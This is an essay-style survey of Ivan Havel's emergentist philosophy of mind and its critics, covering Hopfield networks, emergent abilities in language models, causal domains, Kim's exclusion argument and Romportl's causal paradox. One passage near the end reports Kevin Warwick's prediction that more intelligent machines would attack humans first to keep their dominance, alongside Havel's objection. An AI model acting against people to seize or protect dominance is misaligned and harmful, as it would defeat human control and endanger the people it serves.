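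The same is true of larger networks. A network of 100 units has about 10³⁰ states, too many to list, but Hopfield's proof still holds. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated the capacity of very large networks of this kind from the rules for the units, and found that recall breaks down when the number of stored random patterns exceeds about 0.14 per unit.

Searle's definition of emergence, from 1997, is easier to satisfy. An emergent property is causally explained by the behaviour of a system's elements, but it belongs to no single element and can't be explained just by adding up the elements' properties. Recall and the solidity of a table both meet this definition. Searle says consciousness does too, because brain processes cause it. Havel is wary of comparing consciousness to solidity, because people more or less know what it means to explain a table's solidity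 by its molecules but have no such idea of how to explain a mind by a brain. He also points out that observers describe solidity from outside, whereas Searle insists that consciousness exists for the subject.

### Is emergence only ignorance?

If emergence only means that people cannot predict a system, it may be a fact about people rather than about the system. Romportl describes such a view, which he calls "analytical", in *Umělé myšlení a kauzální paradox emergentních systémů*. On this view, emergent systems obey complicated nonlinear equations, and they seem to produce something new only because observers do not know the equations or cannot solve them. The impression would disappear if an observer tried for long enough. Some unpredictability would remain, because small errors in measuring the starting conditions can grow large, but that would be noise and not a new kind of phenomenon.

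Romportl replies from phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. People encounter an object's shape rather than its inner structure, and they see red rather than an electromagnetic field. Physics can describe the structure and the field, but this does not explain why people encounter the shape and the colour instead. In *Consciousness and Causal Paradox of Emergent Systems* (2005), Romportl had already taken the idea further, holding that emergence exists because human minds have limits, and that an emergent phenomenon ceases to exist if an observer goes beyond those limits.

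This reply takes experience seriously, but it makes emergence depend on an observer with a mind, so emergence can hardly explain how minds came about. It also means the objection is right that a better-placed observer would find nothing emergent.

Statistical physics provides a better answer. Havel remarks that physicists explain the pressure and temperature of a gas by the laws of mechanics but never apply those laws to each molecule, and he invites the reader to try solving the equations for all the molecules in an inflated balloon. In *Cybernetics Still Alive* (Havel, 2008), he adds that describing a gas by its large-scale properties can even improve understanding. The same is true of the small memory. Five different starting points lead to the same pattern, and the word "recall" describes that fact. Recall is not an illusion, even to someone who has calculated what happens to all 16 states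 and knows everything about the units.

The reply supports only the use of higher-level descriptions, but both definitions require reduction to fail. The best candidate for such a failure is the phenomenal component. Havel notes that Churchland's definition can express property dualism, the view that the mind is the brain but the qualities of experience are emergent with respect to it. The emergentist thesis therefore has a modest reading, on which the mind is like recall, and a much stronger one, on which experience does not reduce to anything physical. A materialist can easily accept the modest reading. Havel classes emergentism as a materialist theory, although his strict definition suits the dualist better. Connectionist models support only the modest reading, because they have demonstrated only performance.

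### Hillis's complaint

Daniel Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 simple processors working at once. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988), he finds the concept of emergence unproductive in practice, because it gives no guidance on how to build an emergent system and no insight into why it would work. He grants that the idea appeals to anyone who wants to build a thinking machine, since intelligence might arise from many simple parts before people understand it. He also suspects that emergence is popular partly because it is obscure. It lets people believe in physical causes while denying that thought has a reductionist explanation, and for some it is "a reassuring fog in which to hide free will".

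Connectionists worked out what to build from definite learning rules. An emergentist can point out that they combined these rules with the concept of emergence and never had to rely on the concept alone, but the rules still deserve the credit for that guidance. Likewise, the energy function explains recall in the four-unit network, and calling recall emergent adds nothing to the explanation.

Havel largely agrees with Hillis. He concedes that his thesis explains the mind by emergence, about which people can say almost nothing specific outside a few special cases. He still considers the thesis very useful as a heuristic for where one might look. That is a fair defence of the thesis as a research strategy, but it means that the thesis cannot count as a theory of the mind.

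### Emergence in present-day networks

The word "emergent" returned to AI in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues used it for abilities that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must get five digits right to earn any credit. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score jumps from about 3% to 59%.

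The Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík argued in "Why Are LLMs' Abilities Emergent?" (2025) that disputes about scoring miss the point. He considers deep neural networks complex nonlinear systems whose large-scale behaviour no one can derive analytically from the activity of single neurons. He concludes that their abilities are genuinely emergent, like phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology, and that this emergence depends on what the systems are like, not only on what people know about them.

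Havlík is right that the shape of a curve doesn't show whether an ability is emergent, since neither of Havel's definitions mentions suddenness. His own conclusion is harder to accept. Nonlinearity does not prevent reduction, because the units of a Hopfield network are nonlinear too. One of his main examples, grokking, also counts against him. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network that had learned in this way added numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. It represented numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them with trigonometric identities. The network's ability to add therefore reduces to its weights and activities, however abruptly it appeared.

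Nobody has given such a complete account of a large language model. Many of these models' abilities are emergent in the epistemic sense, meaning that no one has managed to reduce them so far, but perhaps only for the time being. There is no good evidence that any of them are emergent in the ontological sense, which requires that no reduction be possible. A computer produces each word of a model's output by applying known operations to known numbers, so nothing in the process obviously prevents a reduction.

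The philosopher Mark Bedau's 1997 notion of weak emergence fits these systems better than either of Havel's definitions. A property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts, but only by simulating the system step by step. Any ability of a language model that people could discover only by running the model would be weakly emergent.

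## Causal domains and the paper's later reception

According to the original emergentist thesis, the mind is at "some higher level" of a complex system, above the neurons. Later in the same Czech study, Havel questions whether the mind belongs in any such hierarchy of levels.

### From levels to domains

Scientists speak of molecular, cellular and mental levels, but Havel finds that they use the word "level" in so many ways that it means little more than one limited view among others. The word also implies an order from lower to higher. He therefore introduces the causal domain, a part of reality within which causal relations appear clear, intelligible and mutually coherent, or at least more so than relations between domains. The chemistry of synapses could be one domain, and the everyday explanation of actions by beliefs and wishes another. A domain has a horizon, towards which researchers'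 understanding and interest fade, rather than a sharp edge. Levels are the special case in which several domains form a single chain, ordered for instance by the size of their objects.

Havel admits that his definition of a causal domain is vague and somewhat circular. People recognise a domain by its clear causal relations, but they learn from domains which relations to regard as clear. He concludes that people partly find domains and partly make them. A boundary between domains may therefore reflect the state of knowledge. For example, chemistry and atomic physics were much more separate before quantum mechanics explained the chemical bond in the late 1920s.

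A computer has a stack of levels because engineers designed each one to fit its neighbours. Nobody designed the brain, and neuroscientists know only a few of its domains well, with much still unexplored between them. Havel doubts that the brain's domains form a tidy hierarchy, and adds that even if they did, the mind would not have to be part of it.

Havel gives the example of face recognition, which connectionists place above the level of neurons and their connections. He suggests that the two levels could be more or less independent and run in parallel because both depend on something deeper. He presents this only as conceivable, and later evidence is against it. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues reported that electrically stimulating a small area of a patient's brain made faces appear distorted, so recognising faces seems to depend on the neurons there.

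Havel's generalised emergentist thesis is that mental states and processes can be conceived as emergent phenomena over a large set of interlinked causal domains. He calls it logically weaker than the original because it allows more theories of the mind. It is also harder to develop, since the links between domains may themselves be emergent. He considers it premature to build a theory of mind on it.

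Only the definitions of emergence can be traced to 1993 with any confidence. *Umělé myšlení a kauzální paradox emergentních systémů* cites Havel's texts of 2000 and 2001 for causal domains, and only the 2001 text for the generalised thesis. Both ideas were in the Czech study by 1999. An English account followed in Havel's *Causal domains and emergent rationality* (2000), a research report from his Center.

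### The fluke and the ant

Havel presented the English paper at a philosophy symposium in Kirchberg, Austria, in August 2000, and it appeared in the symposium volume, Brogaard and Smith's *Rationality and Irrationality* (2001). One of his examples is a parasitic worm, the lancet liver fluke. The adult lives in sheep and other grazing animals, but the young must first pass through an ant. Sheep do not seek out ants, but an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and grips it with its jaws until a sheep swallows the ant.

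This looks like a clever solution to the fluke's problem, but it is hard to say whose solution it is. No fluke knows what a sheep is. The fluke that settles in the ant's brain does not benefit, because only the others, in the ant's abdomen, infect the sheep. Evolution, which has no aims, produced the behaviour over a very long time.

Havel answers that the strategy belongs to a "Fluke System" that includes both the evolving species and the lives of individual flukes. Inherited traits shape what each fluke does, and the successes and failures of individuals gradually change what later flukes inherit. The time scales of the two domains differ so much that even ordinary words mean different things in each. When biologists say that small animals grow on islands, they usually mean that a species becomes larger over many generations.

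A simple calculation shows how the domains connect. Suppose one fluke in a thousand carries a variant that makes ants climb, which doubles the fluke's chance of reaching a sheep. If nothing else differs, the ratio of the new variant to the old doubles every generation. After ten generations it has risen from 1:999 to 1,024:999, so flukes with the new variant are in the majority.

The fluke is a good example of a system that people understand better by considering several domains together, but it doesn't show that reduction fails, because natural selection explains the links between the domains. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how neurons give rise to experience. The fluke therefore illustrates the generalised thesis but provides little evidence for it.

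Havel applies the same idea to Garry Kasparov's defeat by a chess computer. The machine only obeyed the laws of physics, and nobody expected its programmer to be an excellent player. Havel credits the victory to a system made up of the running machine, the program's play and the programmer's thinking. The programmer's share can be much smaller than Havel assumed. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, with no chess knowledge except the rules.

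### Can causes cross between domains?

A person sees a snake and freezes. In the mental domain, seeing the snake causes the freezing. In the neural domain, activity in the brain's visual areas causes activity in the motor areas that blocks movement. John Searle regards these as one causal sequence described at two levels. Havel thinks this claim is too strong without a theory of how the domains connect, and says only that one sequence accompanies the other. He calls this causal parallelism and admits that it is scientifically vague.

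Havel is similarly cautious about free will. Searle argues that people who deliberate experience a gap between their reasons and their decision, and that nothing fills it. Havel takes this to mean that nothing *in the mental domain* fills it, which leaves open whether something in another domain does. Biologists likewise treat mutations as random when they discuss evolution, although each mutation may have a chemical cause.

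In his 2008 essay on cybernetics, Havel discusses how higher and lower levels influence each other. For example, a language changes over centuries and a sentence takes seconds, but what people say gradually changes the language, and the language provides the words and rules they use. Havel thinks that upward influence is relatively easy to explain, often by statistics, but that downward causation, the influence of a whole on its parts, is much less understood. Downward causation is clearest in human societies, where people hear about large-scale events and change their behaviour. This is not mysterious, because the news reaches each person through ordinary signals.

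The mind is a harder case because when someone decides to vote and raises a hand, a mental event seems to affect neurons and muscles immediately. Havel mentions this problem but leaves it aside as beyond the scope of his essay. He prefers to use "causation" only for relations within a domain and "efficacy" for influence between domains, but this distinction leaves open whether a decision can affect a neuron.

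In the 1990s, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an influential argument that an irreducible decision cannot do so. Havel's essay cites Kim only for a passing use of the term "causal domain". Applied to the raised hand, Kim's argument runs as follows:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The hand rises because of activity in the brain.
2. If the decision is irreducible, it is not the same thing as that activity.
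3. An event with a sufficient cause has no other, separate cause, except in rare cases such as two bullets hitting a victim at the same moment.
4. The decision therefore does not cause the hand to rise.

Kim extended this to mental effects. Suppose a pain leads to a wish to see a doctor. The wish depends on a brain state, so the pain can produce the wish only by producing that state, which already has a physical cause.

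An emergentist could reply that some physical events have no sufficient physical cause, but this would mean that physics is incomplete inside the brain, and there is no good evidence of that. Stephen Yablo's 1992 work suggests a better reply. A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color is sufficient for the peck, yet it is natural to say that the bird pecked because the triangle was red, since it would have pecked at crimson too. Both explanations can be true, because being scarlet is one way of being red. Similarly, many different brain states might be ways of making the same decision.

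This reply works if mental states are like recall in a Hopfield network, which people can describe without specifying every unit. It does not help if no physical description captures experience, because brain activity would then not be a way of having the experience in the sense that scarlet is a way of being red. Causal parallelism has the same weakness, because if the neural sequence is enough to make the person freeze, the experience of seeing the snake seems to have no causal role.

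### Romportl's causal paradox

Romportl tried to answer the question mathematically in his 2005 English paper and in a fuller Czech version in 2007. He used the Czech mathematician Petr Vopěnka's alternative set theory, which can represent things with vague boundaries.

One example is a heap of a million grains of sand. If it is still a heap after someone removes some number of grains, it will still be a heap after they remove one more. Yet removing all million leaves nothing. In ordinary set theory, the numbers of grains that someone can remove and still leave a heap would have a largest member, so at that point removing one more grain would stop it being a heap. Vopěnka's theory treats these numbers as a *semiset*, a vaguely bounded part of a sharply bounded, finite set. All its members are below a million, but none is the largest.

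Romportl's argument has four main steps:

1. **A domain has a vague boundary.** Anyone who counts neurotransmitters as part of the neural domain will also include synapses, neurons and networks of neurons. The weather is clearly outside, but no phenomenon is the last one inside. Romportl therefore models the domain as a semiset.
2. **Neural effects form a union.** He assigns to each neural phenomenon the set of its direct effects within the domain. Putting all these sets together gives every neural phenomenon that has a neural cause.
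3. **The rest forms an intersection.** He places these neural effects in a larger, sharply bounded set that also contains mental phenomena, and then takes them away. By a theorem of Vopěnka's, the remainder consists of whatever a certain series of sets has in common.
4. **He interprets the sets in this series as effects.** Each is supposed to contain what one neural phenomenon causes outside the neural domain. Since a mental phenomenon in the remainder belongs to all of them, every neural phenomenon causes it.

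This would mean that if blocking the reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, relieves someone's depression, then increasing reabsorption also relieves it. Romportl rejects this and concludes that causation cannot cross between domains at all, and that the relation between serotonin and depression must be of some other kind. Giving the neural domain a sharp boundary would avoid the paradox, but in his view the results would then be about a different domain.

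The paradox comes from the fourth step. Vopěnka's theorem guarantees that some series of sets has the remainder in common, but not that those sets contain effects. In the sand example, the remainder consists of the numbers of grains whose removal does *not* leave a heap. One starts with all the numbers from 0 to a million and subtracts 0, then 1, then 2, and so on through the semiset. Each subtraction leaves one set in the series. A million belongs to all of these sets because it is not in the semiset. Mental phenomena likewise stay in Romportl's remainder because they are not among the neural effects he subtracts, which does not show what causes them.

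One can also describe cross-domain causation without the paradox. Suppose exactly one neural event relieves a person's depression. The set of mental effects then contains "relief" for that event and is empty for all others. This is consistent with Vopěnka's theory. Romportl excludes it only by requiring the effects to account for the whole remainder, which may include phenomena that are not mental.

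The model therefore does not show that causation stops at the boundary between domains. This matters because Romportl uses the paradox to argue that nobody could construct a thinking system from a plan, since the plan would have to state how events in the underlying medium cause mental ones. Havel's argument that designers cannot specify experience does not depend on the model.

### Natural minds in artificial systems

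Romportl left open that a mind might arise through simulated evolution or long trial and error, though he doubted that "artificial" would be the right word for it. In *Beyond Artificial Dreams, or There and Back Again* (2012), Romportl, Grey and Daněk went further and argued that such a mind would be natural. The essay is playful, and one author appears as Gandalf T. Grey, a "freelance sage" from Tolkien's Valinor.

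They call something artificial to the extent that language can capture it, and natural to the extent that it cannot. People can learn almost everything about a plastic garden table from its designer's drawings, but no description conveys the exact grain, feel and smell of an old wooden one. A symbolic program is like the plastic table, because its engineer knows what makes it work. If a mind emerged from 100 billion interacting elements, its engineers would know what they had built but not what made it think. On this view, emergent AI, unlike symbolic AI, can produce something natural.

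The essay describes a real change in the engineer's role, but its criterion does not separate symbolic from emergent AI. Cyc, a symbolic system that Douglas Lenat started in 1984, contains millions of statements, far more than anyone could keep in mind, while a computer can print every number in a neural network. People lack an explanation of the network that they can understand, though researchers may eventually find one. By this criterion, a mind would become less natural as people came to understand it, even if the mind stayed the same.

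Havel wrote a chapter in 2012 on the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. In 1999 he had already examined a prediction of this kind by the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick. Warwick argued that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, that machines would soon be more intelligent, and that the machines would then attack first to protect their dominance. Havel objected that Warwick tied intelligence to the number and density of neurons and the quality of their connections. He thought this hidden assumption came from the popularity of neural networks at the time, and that such assumptions often decide whether a forecast is right. His objection weakens Warwick's argument but does not show that machines will remain less capable than people.

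### Citations of the 1993 paper

"Artificial Thought and Emergent Mind" has few known citations, all in Czech writing. They appear in Havel's own Czech study, the treatise on human thinking, and Romportl's 2007 chapter, which cites the paper for the definitions of emergence.

Havel's later work reached English readers without reference to "Artificial Thought and Emergent Mind". Romportl's 2005 paper cites Havel's text on causal domains instead. Havel named his 1992 paper on connectionism and several works from 1996 onwards as sources for his 2008 essay, but not the 1993 Chambéry paper. No substantial discussion of the 1993 paper outside Czech writing has come to light.
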